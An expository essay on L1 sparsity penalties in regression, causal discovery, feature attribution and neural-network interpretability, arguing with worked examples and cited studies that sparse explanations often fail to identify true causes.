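# L1 sparsity penalties on learned attribution and causal matrices, and whether sparse explanations show true causes

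## What an L1 penalty does and what counts as a true cause

An L1 penalty is a term added to a training objective, equal to a constant times the sum of the absolute values of chosen numbers. Every non-zero number increases the penalty, so training drives many of them to exactly zero. Researchers apply it to tables that show which inputs matter to a prediction, which variables in a data set drive others, or which parts of a neural network feed later parts. When most entries are zero, the table is short enough to read, and readers may take the remaining entries as a list of causes.

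Take an invented example. A farm office predicts three outcomes from three yearly measurements, and a linear model fitted without any penalty gives these weights:

| | Wheat yield | River level | Weed cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella sales | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Fertiliser | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Frost days | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

With an L1 penalty of moderate strength the same data give:

| | Wheat yield | River level | Weed cover |
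|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella sales | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fertiliser | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Frost days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the nine entries remain nonzero under the penalty, but not all of them represent causes. Fertiliser probably does feed both the wheat and the weeds. The largest entry links umbrella sales to wheat, but banning umbrellas would not change the harvest, because rain affects both umbrella sales and wheat. Frost does damage wheat, but the penalty has removed it altogether. A reader cannot tell from the second table which entries are spurious or that a real influence is missing.

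### How the penalty makes zeros

The constant in the penalty, written λ, is the penalty strength. It sets how much the penalty counts relative to fit to the data. People usually want to reduce the L0 count, the number of non-zero entries, but minimising it directly means searching through subsets of entries, which soon becomes infeasible. The L1 sum is a tractable approximation to the L0 count. The entries that remain non-zero after fitting form the support, and shrinkage is the amount by which the penalty moves those entries towards zero. In the example, the support has four entries, and shrinkage reduced the entry for umbrella sales from 2.0 to 1.5.

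The best-known L1 method is the lasso, a form of linear regression that Tibshirani (1996) proposed in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. He wanted to lower prediction error and to find a small subset of predictors that a person could interpret. Subset selection, the older method for finding such a subset, keeps or drops each predictor outright, and a small change in the data can produce a very different result. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, is more stable but keeps every predictor in the model.

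The arithmetic is easiest to see for a single coefficient. Let s be its unpenalised estimate, and assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and on a common scale, so that each coefficient is a separate problem. The penalised estimate is the value of α that minimises

½(α − s)² + λ|α|.

The absolute value has a kink at zero, so the solution goes by cases, which *A survey of sparse representation* (2016) sets out:

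- If α is positive, the derivative is α − s + λ, which vanishes at α = s − λ. That answer is positive only when s is greater than λ.
- If α is negative, the derivative is α − s − λ, which vanishes at α = s + λ. That answer is negative only when s is less than −λ.
- If s lies between −λ and λ, neither case has a solution, and the minimum sits at the kink, α = 0.

The rule α = sign(s) · max(|s| − λ, 0) is called soft-thresholding. It moves every estimate towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. The second column below shows the result of applying it to the wheat column with λ = 0.5. The other two columns use the same λ, one with a squared penalty, ½λα², and the other with a fixed penalty of λ for each non-zero entry, which penalises the L0 count directly.

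| Unpenalised estimate | L1 penalty | Squared penalty | L0 charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

The squared penalty yields no zeros because its solution is s/(1 + λ), which is non-zero for any finite λ unless s is already zero. Its pull on a coefficient α is λα, which weakens as the coefficient shrinks, while the L1 pull stays at λ until the coefficient reaches zero. Tibshirani gives a geometric explanation for two coefficients. A bound on the sum of their absolute values confines them to a square with its corners on the axes. The contours of equal error often first touch that square at a corner, where one coefficient is zero. A bound on the sum of squares confines them to a disc, which has no corners.

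The L1 penalty only approximates the L0 penalty, as the L0 column shows. At the same λ, the L0 penalty keeps an entry when ½s² exceeds λ, which here means |s| is above 1. It therefore drops fertiliser, which the L1 penalty retains, and leaves umbrella sales at full size. The L1 penalty also distorts proportions. The entry for umbrella sales was about three times as large as the one for fertiliser before the penalty and fifteen times as large after it. Analysts who care about sizes therefore often refit the surviving entries without the penalty.

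Real inputs are usually correlated, and the fit may keep one member of a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditions under which it keeps the right member are demanding. Units also matter, because recording a distance in kilometres instead of metres multiplies its coefficient, and therefore its penalty, by 1,000. Tibshirani therefore standardizes all predictors first. A penalty artefact is a zero, an entry or an arrow that comes from the penalty, or from a choice of units or coordinates, and matches no fact in the system.

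His own data example shows that a variable's place in the support can be uncertain. From eight clinical measures of men about to have prostate surgery, the lasso kept three as predictors of prostate specific antigen: cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles. He then refitted the model on 200 resampled versions of the data. The central 90% of the refitted coefficients included zero for prostate weight and the five measures the lasso had dropped, but not for cancer volume or vesicle invasion. He had chosen the amount of shrinkage by estimated prediction error, which is the usual practice but does not test whether a predictor is a cause.

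### Influence tables and the vocabulary of causes

An attribution matrix is a table of scores for how much each input or part of a model contributes to each output or later part. The scores often come from the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. For a linear model the Jacobian is the table of weights, but for a neural network it changes with the input, so an entry that is zero at one input may be nonzero at another.

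A causal matrix makes a bolder statement. It is a weighted adjacency matrix, a square table with the same variables along both sides, whose non-zero entries are read as arrows from cause to effect. Behind it stands a structural equation model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes plus noise. In the linear case the equation for variable j is X_j = w_jᵀX + z_j, where w_j is column j of the matrix W and z_j is the noise. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, learn W from data by minimising

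(1/2n)‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁,

where n is the number of observations and ‖W‖₁ the sum of absolute entries, under the constraint that the arrows form no loops. The one matrix holds both the graph and the strength of each arrow, as *A survey of Bayesian Network structure learning* (2021) explains, and the L1 term penalises complicated graphs.

The usual score for a learned graph is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into another. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in human immune cells, for which biologists accept a network of 20 edges. It returned 16 edges with an SHD of 22, which is worse than the 20 that a graph with no edges would score.

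An arrow is a claim about what would happen under an intervention, that is, if someone set a variable from outside and so cut it off from its usual causes. The main obstacle to reading arrows off passive observations is the confounder, a common cause of two variables, as rain is of umbrella sales and wheat. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, put the difference into a formula. Suppose a hidden variable drives X₁, X₂ and X₃, and each of these affects Y. Observing that X₁ = x₁ also changes what one should expect of X₂ and X₃. Setting X₁ to x₁ does not. The effect of the intervention is therefore

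E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = ∫ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] p(x₂, x₃) dx₂ dx₃,

whereas plain observation averages over p(x₂, x₃ | x₁).

Researchers can easily intervene on a neural network because they can overwrite any number inside it while it runs. In an ablation, they replace the activity of one part of the model with zero (zero ablation), its average over some data (mean ablation) or another value, then measure the change in output. Ablations are the standard evidence for a circuit, a small subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The parts of a circuit can be individual neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. SAEs are often trained with an L1 penalty on those features.

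### Causes in the world and causes in the model

The word "cause" means two things in this literature. A cause in the world is a variable that would change the outcome in the real system if someone changed it. A cause in the model is an input or part of a trained model that changes the model's output when someone changes it. Janzing and colleagues separate the two formally by giving each feature two symbols, one for the true property of an object and one for the value input to the algorithm. The input values cause the output by construction, whatever the causal relations between the true properties.

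*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studied about 270,000 purchases at a German online furniture shop that shipped goods before collecting payment. Customers using iOS defaulted less often than those using Android, and the difference was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. The researchers interpret the phone as a proxy for income, which is harder to collect. Suppose a lender fits a sparse model to such data and the operating system keeps a nonzero coefficient. The operating system is then a cause in the model, because changing that field from Android to iOS improves the score. But it is unlikely to be a cause of default in the world, because giving applicants iPhones does not raise their income. Berg and colleagues add that consumers may change their behaviour once lenders use such signals widely, which could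 make the proxy less useful.

The kind of cause an explanation should report depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, compares two versions of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each input a share of the difference between one output and the average output. The interventional version breaks the correlations between inputs, and the observational version keeps them. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, a model returns its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is ½ above average. The interventional version credits the whole ½ to the first input, while the observational version credits ¼ to each input, including the one the model ignores.

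That is the wrong answer for someone refused a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a default model on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and set the top-ranked features to their average values one at a time. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default far more than following the other ranking.

Their second experiment had the opposite result. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso. The interventional scores, which were faithful to the lasso, recovered fewer of the 40 true genes than the observational scores did, because the lasso had picked only a few genes from groups of correlated genes. Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which adds a squared penalty and spreads weight across such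 groups, also increased the number of true genes recovered. The response was simulated, so the experiment provides little evidence about leukaemia, but it clearly shows that an accurate account of a sparse model can be a worse guide to the system that produced the data than a less accurate one.

### Three places where the penalty can act

What a zero means depends on what the penalty was pressing on.

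An L1 penalty can act on the model being trained, as it does in the lasso and in a causal matrix learned under an L1 term. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, do something similar to small language models trained on Python code, but they fix the number of non-zero weights (the L0 count) directly, by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. A zero weight means that the connection is absent for every input, so *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) treats such zeros as trivially interpretable. Two parts with a zero between them may still influence each other indirectly, through other parts of the model. About the world, a zero shows only that the model could fit the data without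 that term at the chosen level of sparsity.

The penalty can also act on the coordinates used to describe a fixed model, as it does in an SAE. A zero then means that a particular feature in this dictionary is off for a particular input. Similarly, the vector (1, 1) has two non-zero coordinates, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes (1.41, 0). This sparsity doesn't show that the new axes mean anything. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an SAE by itself supplies a sparse basis that reconstructs the training activations well, but doesn't show that the basis is unique. Gao and colleagues raise a related concern that circuits built in learned coordinates may reflect the chosen abstractions as well as the model's mechanisms.

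Finally, the penalty can act on a summary fitted to a fixed model. To find the circuit for one task, Gao and colleagues freeze the trained model, attach an on–off mask to every node, and train the masks to keep task error and circuit size low. A node whose mask is off stays at its average activity. A zero in such a summary means that leaving the part out increased the task error less than it reduced the penalty. The part remains in the model, which may use it for other tasks.

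One of their circuits decides whether a string of Python code should close with a single or a double quotation mark. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 appear as zeros in the summary, though their weights in the model are non-zero.

### From "sparse" to "causal" in four premises

To get from a sparse table to a list of true causes, a reader has to accept four things:

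1. The real dependencies are few.
2. The penalty keeps the right ones.
3. What it keeps is causal and not merely predictive.
4. It is causal in the system that the reader asks about.

The first premise is about the system, and the penalty imposes it whether or not it holds. Suppose that one input has a weight of 2.0 and a hundred others have weights of 0.3, all of them independent and on the same scale. Soft-thresholding at λ = 0.5 keeps the first input and deletes the rest. The variance an input contributes is the square of its weight, so the deleted inputs account for 9 units of variance and the remaining input for 4. The resulting table would be easy to read but would omit most of what affects the outcome.

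The second premise can fail even when the dependencies really are few, as when a correlated stand-in displaces the variable that does the work.

A feature can predict an outcome without causing it, even when the L1 penalty selects the right predictors. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) constructs a data set with five features, of which only the first two cause the outcome. A linear model fitted to it explains 94% of the variance, with weights of 0.329, 0.323, −0.327, 0.342 and 0.334. The weights are similar in size, and the largest belongs to a feature that is not a cause. An L1 penalty depends only on the size of the weights, so it cannot separate the causes from the other features here. An intervention could separate them, as could assumptions strong enough to replace one.

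Ablations let researchers intervene on neural networks, but the conclusions they support are limited. According to Joshi and colleagues, an ablation that changes a model's behaviour supports a claim about that kind of edit on the prompts tested. It does not show that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour arises, or that the effect will hold on new prompts.

The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook because the evidence for the third can be so strong. A lender can change the operating-system field in a credit model a million times and prove that it affects the score. That proof is enough for a rejected applicant, or for an auditor checking what the lender's software does, but a regulator who wants to know why people fail to repay learns almost nothing from it. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls this distinction between the causal structure of a model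 and that of the phenomenon it describes crucial but easily overlooked.

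## Penalising importance scores so that few inputs are shown

An importance score measures how strongly a trained model's output depends on one of its inputs, so a list of high-scoring inputs is at best a list of what causes the model's output. Developers can shorten the list by penalising the scores during training, which changes the model, or by fitting a sparse summary to a fixed model, which only omits inputs from the explanation.

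### Penalties on input gradients

A network's gradient with respect to its inputs gives the rate at which the output changes when each input moves slightly. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *The Neural LASSO*, trained networks to have sparse gradients by minimising

H(y, ŷ) + λ‖∇ₓH(1/K, ŷ)‖₁.

H is cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. The first term compares the true label y with the prediction ŷ. The H in the second term compares the prediction with a uniform guess over the K classes, which indicates how certain the network is, so the penalty grows with every input to which that certainty is sensitive. For comparison, Ross and colleagues trained other networks with an L1 penalty on the weights. They counted a feature as relevant to an example if its gradient was at least a tenth as large as the largest one.

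Each cell below gives the AUC (the probability that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) and, in brackets, the average number of relevant features.

| Task | No penalty | L1 on weights | L1 on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.943 (8) | 0.961 (5) | 0.994 (2) |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.905 (35) | 0.910 (15) | 0.910 (9) |
| Death from sepsis in hospital | 0.708 (35) | 0.816 (27) | 0.827 (20) |
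| Newsgroup of a post | 0.900 (4,167) | 0.862 (269) | 0.820 (35) |

In the synthetic data, the label depended on the product of two features, and which two varied from one region of the data to another. The gradient penalty helped the network learn to use just two features in each region, which was correct. In the task of distinguishing posts in an atheist newsgroup from posts in a Christian one, the penalty cut the relevant words from 4,167 to 35 but made the classifier clearly worse. Ross and colleagues conclude that sparsity is not a useful assumption for that data set. The short list of words may describe the penalised network well, but it does not explain the more accurate network trained without the penalty.

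Image researchers have used the same idea to reduce noise in attribution maps, which colour each pixel by its score. *L1-Norm Gradient Penalty for Noise Reduction of Attribution Maps* (Kiritoshi, Tanno and Izumitani, 2019) adds an L1 gradient penalty because maps from networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations, are very noisy. Here too, the cleaner map describes a different network from the one that produced the noisy map. The penalty sometimes achieves little. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Ross and colleagues found that it reduced the number of relevant pixel values only from 1,472 to 1,432, while accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points.

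### Attribution priors

Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so a zero gradient is weak evidence that an input doesn't matter. Suppose a model returns x when x is below 1, and returns 1 otherwise. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, yet lowering x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. A network can reduce a gradient penalty by becoming flat around the training examples, even though larger changes to the input still change its output.

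Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, put the penalty on a better score. Their general objective is

L(θ; X, y) + λΩ(Φ(θ, X)),

where L is the ordinary training loss, Φ is the attribution matrix of the model with parameters θ, and Ω is any differentiable penalty on that matrix. They call Ω an attribution prior. For Φ they use expected gradients, which score input i as the average of

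(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

over reference examples x′ from the training data and over values of α between 0 and 1. The formula adds up the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the example. In the case above, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 after that, so the score is 3 × ⅓ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. One extra gradient calculation per training step is enough to train with this score.

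Erion and colleagues chose not to use L1 for sparsity, because an L1 penalty also favours small values. Four attributions of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have an L1 sum of 1, while four attributions of 0.125 have a sum of 0.5, so the list with no zeros gets the lower penalty. They instead rewarded a high Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for income inequality, which depends on how the attribution is distributed and not on its total. To test this, they predicted ten-year survival from medical records, training on only 100 patients at a time and repeating the experiment 200 times. The Gini prior produced sparser and more accurate networks than the other penalties, and an L1 penalty on gradients did poorly on both sparsity and accuracy. The result supports using sparsity to reduce overfitting when data are scarce, but the experiment didn't test whether the highly scored measurements affect survival.

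### Masks on a fixed model

Fitting a mask leaves the model's parameters alone. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest part of an image whose removal most reduces a classifier's score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, writes the objective as

f(P_z(x)) + λ‖z‖₁ + μTV(z).

Each entry of z, between 0 and 1, sets how much of one pixel to erase. P_z(x) is the image after erasing, and f is the classifier's score for the class. The L1 term is the erased area. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring entries and so favours smooth patches over scattered dots. The counterpart of this deletion mask is the preservation mask, which marks the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high when the rest is erased.

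The two can disagree about the same decision. Take an invented spam filter that gives "lottery" and "prize" a weight of 6 each, with a constant of −3, and converts the total to a probability with the logistic function. A message contains both words. A preservation mask keeps or drops each word whole, at a charge of 0.1 per word kept:

| Words kept | Probability of spam | Probability minus charge |
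|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Lottery" only | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| "Prize" only | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The best mask keeps only one word, and it could be either, because the filter weighs both equally. The zero on the other word is therefore an artefact of the penalty. A deletion mask with the same penalty marks both words, because erasing one lowers the probability by only 0.05, while erasing both lowers it by 0.95. Retraining the filter under a sparsity penalty could produce one that ignores "prize", and a zero on that word would then be accurate.

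The smoothing term can also make a mask look better while its kept pixels support the model's prediction less well. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) measured this support, or completeness, by pasting the kept pixels onto random training images and averaging the classifier's confidence in the original class. Adding a total-variation term, or learning the mask at low resolution and enlarging it, made the masks look better but lowered their completeness scores.

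### Short explanations without a sparse model

A decision may depend on very few features even when the model uses all of them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, measure this with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), which compares a person's record with a reference, such as the typical values among people who received the opposite decision. SEV− is the smallest number of features that must change from the person's values to the reference values to flip the decision. SEV+ is the smallest number that must change from the reference values to the person's values to produce the person's decision. If adding a credit history would reverse a loan refusal, the applicant's SEV− is 1, however many features the lender's model has.

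On a German credit data set with 20 features, the average SEV− was 1.58 for both a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, against 1.29 for a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. On census data, 88% of the L1 model's coefficients were zero, and its average SEV+ was 1.95. Sun and colleagues also trained logistic regressions directly for low SEV+. Those models had no zero coefficients, but their average SEV+ was 1.00, the lowest possible value. A developer who wants short explanations for individual decisions therefore doesn't need an L1 penalty on the model.

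A low SEV shows that a few features suffice for a decision, but not which others would also suffice. Sun and colleagues' data include a 19-year-old man who a model predicts will reoffend. Lowering his prior crimes from three to one reverses the prediction, and so does lowering his juvenile misdemeanours from two to zero. An explanation that gives only one of these changes is correct but omits the other. The second change also leaves his total of juvenile crimes at three, even though that total seems to include the two misdemeanours it removes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that causal relations among features can invalidate such changes, and that correcting for this requires knowing the causal graph.

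### Fixed limits in place of λ

The penalty strength λ is hard to set because a user can't tell beforehand how many entries a given value will leave. Much of the later work replaces it with a limit that the user sets directly. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) finds the mask of a fixed area that gives the highest network output, then repeats this for other areas to find the smallest mask that reaches a chosen output. L1 area terms are still used, however. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), which explains the choices of agents that play video games, reports that an L1 term gave faster training and more faithful masks than another area penalty.

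She (2025), in *Beyond Additivity*, applies a fixed limit to Shapley values. The method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, starts from the worth ν_A of each subset A of features, for example the share of variance that a model explains when it has only those features. It then chooses scores β and an increasing function T to minimise

Σ_A w(A) [T(ν_A) − Σ_{j∈A} T(β_j)]²,

where w(A) are the standard Shapley weights and at most s of the scores may be non-zero. A scaling condition rules out the trivial solution in which everything is zero. The function T is there because worths often don't add up. Two copies of one measurement might each explain 40% of the variance alone and still only 40% together. She gives three reasons for limiting the L0 count instead of using L1: λ needs laborious tuning, shrinkage distorts the scores, and L1 often selects the wrong features when predictors are correlated.

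In simulations with three relevant features, the method found all three in every run at low noise, and 62% of them on average in the hardest setting, with 25 features and high noise. These recovery rates are weaker evidence that it finds the right features than they first appear, because the method had 50% more slots than there were relevant features, and filling the spare slots with irrelevant features didn't lower the rate.

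She also reanalysed Tibshirani's prostate data with cancer volume as the outcome. Ordinary Shapley values ranked seminal vesicle invasion third, with more than 10% of the total importance, while the new method gave it almost none. She treats the low score as correct because other selection methods also drop the variable and the urological literature does not describe it as a primary driver. Agreement among selection methods shows that the variable adds little to a prediction once the others are included, but it doesn't show whether the variable is a cause. Invasion is also more plausibly a result of a tumour's growth than a cause of it.

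### Sparse attention as an explanation

The attention weights in many language models look like an attribution matrix. An attention layer gives each position in a text a weight and takes the weighted average of the internal vectors at those positions. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so their L1 norm is always 1 and an L1 penalty would have no effect. To get sparse weights, researchers instead change the rule that produces them. The usual rule, softmax, turns scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 into weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, and can never give an exact zero. An alternative called sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets any negative results to zero, much as soft-thresholding does. For the same scores, it gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

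Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether the words with non-zero attention weights are the ones that influence the model. They trained transformers and LSTMs on three text classification tasks, computing the weights with softmax, sparsemax and a rule with adjustable sparsity. The weights apply to internal vectors, and the vector at a word's position also carries information from other words. To measure this mixing, they calculated how much each input word influenced each vector and took the entropy of those influences, scaled so that 0 means a single word has all the influence and 1 means every word has an equal share. Average entropies ran from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax, so making the attention sparse hardly reduced the mixing.

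Meister and colleagues also compared attention weights on film reviews with two direct measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and the other on deleting the word. The correlation fell as attention became sparser. They suggest that a model pushed to attend to few positions may spread information differently among its internal vectors, and they conclude that sparse attention may make attention weights even less plausible as an explanation. They acknowledge that neither measure is a ground truth, and they cite one earlier study in which sparse attention helped.

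In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing language models with a gate on every attention edge, the link through which one position can receive information from another. The model computes the probability that each gate is open, and training minimises the sum of these probabilities while keeping the prediction loss below a set target. This sum is both the L1 norm of the probabilities and the expected number of open gates (the L0 count). In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, 0.44% of the edges remained active with a target loss of 2.29, compared with a loss of 2.25 for the original model.

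Draye and colleagues then used ablations to look for circuits. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) and up to a hundred times fewer edges to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. Interventions are better evidence than the weights alone, which were all that earlier readers of attention maps used. But the small circuits belong to the fine-tuned model, and the two models' similar losses don't show that the original computed its answers the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, identifies the need for fine-tuning as the method's limitation.

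### When the survivors get the name "causal"

Some researchers go further and treat the features that survive a penalty as causes in the world. Zhai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *CaberNet*, predict the energy that air conditioning uses in offices, from data such as outdoor temperature, indoor light, air pressure and whether it is a working day. Each feature i has a learned number αᵢ, which the logistic function σ converts to an importance fᵢ between 0 and 1. The training objective includes the penalty

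λ₁Σfᵢ + λ₂ΣH(fᵢ),

where H(fᵢ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability fᵢ, highest at ½ and zero at 0 and 1. The L1 term pulls every importance down, and the entropy term pushes each one towards 0 or 1. Together they create a tipping point at σ(λ₁/λ₂), which is always above ½. Left to the penalty alone, an importance below that point falls towards 0 and one above it rises towards 1.

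A feature passes the threshold by reducing prediction error. Zhai and colleagues call the features that pass "superior causal" and the rest "inferior causal", but the objective contains no intervention, and the threshold depends on the ratio of two constants that the developers chose. Their stated target for the model is the Markov blanket of energy use, the smallest set of variables that makes all others redundant for predicting it. This set includes the effects of energy use and the other causes of those effects, as well as the causes of energy use itself.

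The evidence is a gain in prediction accuracy on data from six office floors in three buildings, each in a different Chinese city. Zhai and colleagues held out one floor at a time and trained on the other five, which included the other floor of the same building. Average normalised error was 0.178, against 0.231 for the best competing method. A version without the gate had an error of 0.206, but it also lacked two other penalties, one against uneven performance across floors and one against correlated internal factors, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed. The importance rankings were similar in all six runs, but this is weak evidence of a stable mechanism because any two runs shared four of their five training floors.

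Several of the scores make more sense as measures of predictive value than of causal influence. Indoor light ranks high, and Zhai and colleagues explain it as a stand-in for the time of day. Indoor temperature, which they describe as a cause of energy use, gets a modest weight because the air conditioning holds it nearly constant, leaving little variation to predict from. Air pressure falls in the "inferior" group, but in a version of the model with five internal factors, it is among the three most influential inputs to four of them. The experiments support the claim that the whole system predicts better on a held-out floor than the models it was compared with, but they give no reason to expect that dimming the lights would save cooling energy.

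### Whether shorter explanations help people

Designers usually justify short explanations by the limits of human memory. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) argues that the preference for short explanations rests on intuition, at least for explanations of the form "if this feature had been different, the decision would have been too". The user studies it cites as evidence that such explanations are generally helpful all changed a single feature, so they couldn't show whether changing two or five would have been worse.

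*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,250 lay people to estimate a model's output. When people could see the model's weights, they did better with two features than with eight. The model was linear, so the task was arithmetic, which is easier with fewer terms.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, set a harder task. They showed 796 participants explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices and asked which model would be more accurate on new listings. Each explanation was a bar chart of 1 to 19 features, showing lasso weights, ridge regression weights, Shapley-based scores or, as a placebo, random numbers.

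| Explanation | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random numbers (placebo) | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 50.9% |
| Lasso | 54.2% |
| Shapley-based scores | 61.6% |

The lasso did no better than the placebo. The number of features shown had an estimated effect of 0.02 on the log-odds of a correct choice (95% interval −0.03 to 0.06) in a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and between listings. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group beat chance by picking the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, although the instructions warned against this.

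The test also disadvantaged the two regressions because participants in those groups had almost no difference to detect. In the version with 19 numeric features, the two lasso models scored 0.450 and 0.439 on the test data, and the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440. The experiment therefore suggests that the benefit of fewer features doesn't extend to every task, but it is weaker evidence that length never matters.

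*Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022) asked people to work out from an explanation which of two bird species a model had predicted. The study varied the length of the explanations because people might score higher simply from seeing more features.

Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for such tests. More than 89% of the 63 participants in the study of game-playing agents said the masks helped them understand the agents' decisions, but the question measured their impression, not whether they could predict what an agent would do. Impressions can also mislead people. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a study in which primary care physicians who received a fuller explanation from a diagnostic system came to rely on it too much, accepting its results even though they knew it could be wrong.

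## Whether the real dependencies are few

Evidence for the first premise has to come from somewhere other than the penalised fit, which looks sparse either way.

### Reasons for expecting few dependencies

The best reason to expect few real dependencies is that mechanisms tend to be local. A thermostat responds to the air around its sensor, and a neuron receives signals only from the cells that connect to it. But locality limits only the direct links between variables at the level where the mechanism operates. The chain A → B → C → D has three direct links but six pairs in which one variable influences another, so a table of total effects would have six nonzero entries for those pairs. Locality also gives little guidance about outcomes such as national income or the crime rate, which add up the results of many local mechanisms.

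Parsimony is mostly a convenience. A model with fewer terms is easier to read, needs fewer measurements and is less likely to overfit when data are scarce. It can have these advantages even when the influences it omits are real.

When a model has too many coefficients to estimate freely, an analyst can "bet on sparsity" by assuming that most of them are zero or nearly zero. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) traces the phrase to Hastie and colleagues (2001). A sparse method works well if the assumption holds and fails if it doesn't, but supporters of the bet argue that no other method would do much better in that case.

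That argument concerns what an analyst can hope to estimate, and it gives no reason to think the real dependencies are few. It also understates the alternatives. Ridge regression doesn't require any coefficients to be zero, and factor models assume that a few common factors summarise the predictors. Giannone and colleagues point out that an analyst who has assumed sparsity can't use the fitted model to measure how sparse the system is. They add that no economic theory implies that predictive models should generally contain only a handful of predictors.

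### Six economic data sets

Giannone and colleagues used a model that could turn out either sparse or dense. Each coefficient βᵢ in a linear regression has a "spike-and-slab" prior:

- with probability 1 − q, βᵢ is exactly zero;
- with probability q, βᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²γ².

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, q is the probability that a predictor enters the model, and γ² sets how large the non-zero coefficients tend to be. A low q with a large γ² gives a few strong predictors, and a q near 1 with a small γ² gives many weak ones. Separating q from γ² matters because a model that can avoid overfitting only by dropping predictors will look sparse almost regardless of the data. The researchers gave q a uniform prior and calculated its posterior distribution, which combines the prior with the data.

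The first test of the method used simulated data with 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 had an effect. Unless the predictors explained very little of the outcome, the posterior came close to the true share of predictors with an effect. A lasso with a standard theoretical choice of λ came close only when few predictors mattered and they explained much of the outcome. When all 100 mattered, it greatly overstated the number of zero coefficients because it removed the many small effects.

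The six real applications gave these results:

| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Most probable values of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | Around 0.23 |
| Economic growth by country | 60 | 90 countries | Near 1 |
| Extra return on US shares over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | Near 1, but barely different from the prior |
| Returns on individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Intermediate |
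| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 state-years | Near 0 |
| US court rulings on the taking of private property | 138 | 312 circuit-years | Near 1 |

Only the murder data were clearly sparse. One control, squared income, entered the model 65% of the time, the next about 10%, and the others much less often. The data on the returns on US shares over Treasury bills contained little information about q, so the usual summary that the other five applications were not sparse is too strong for that one.

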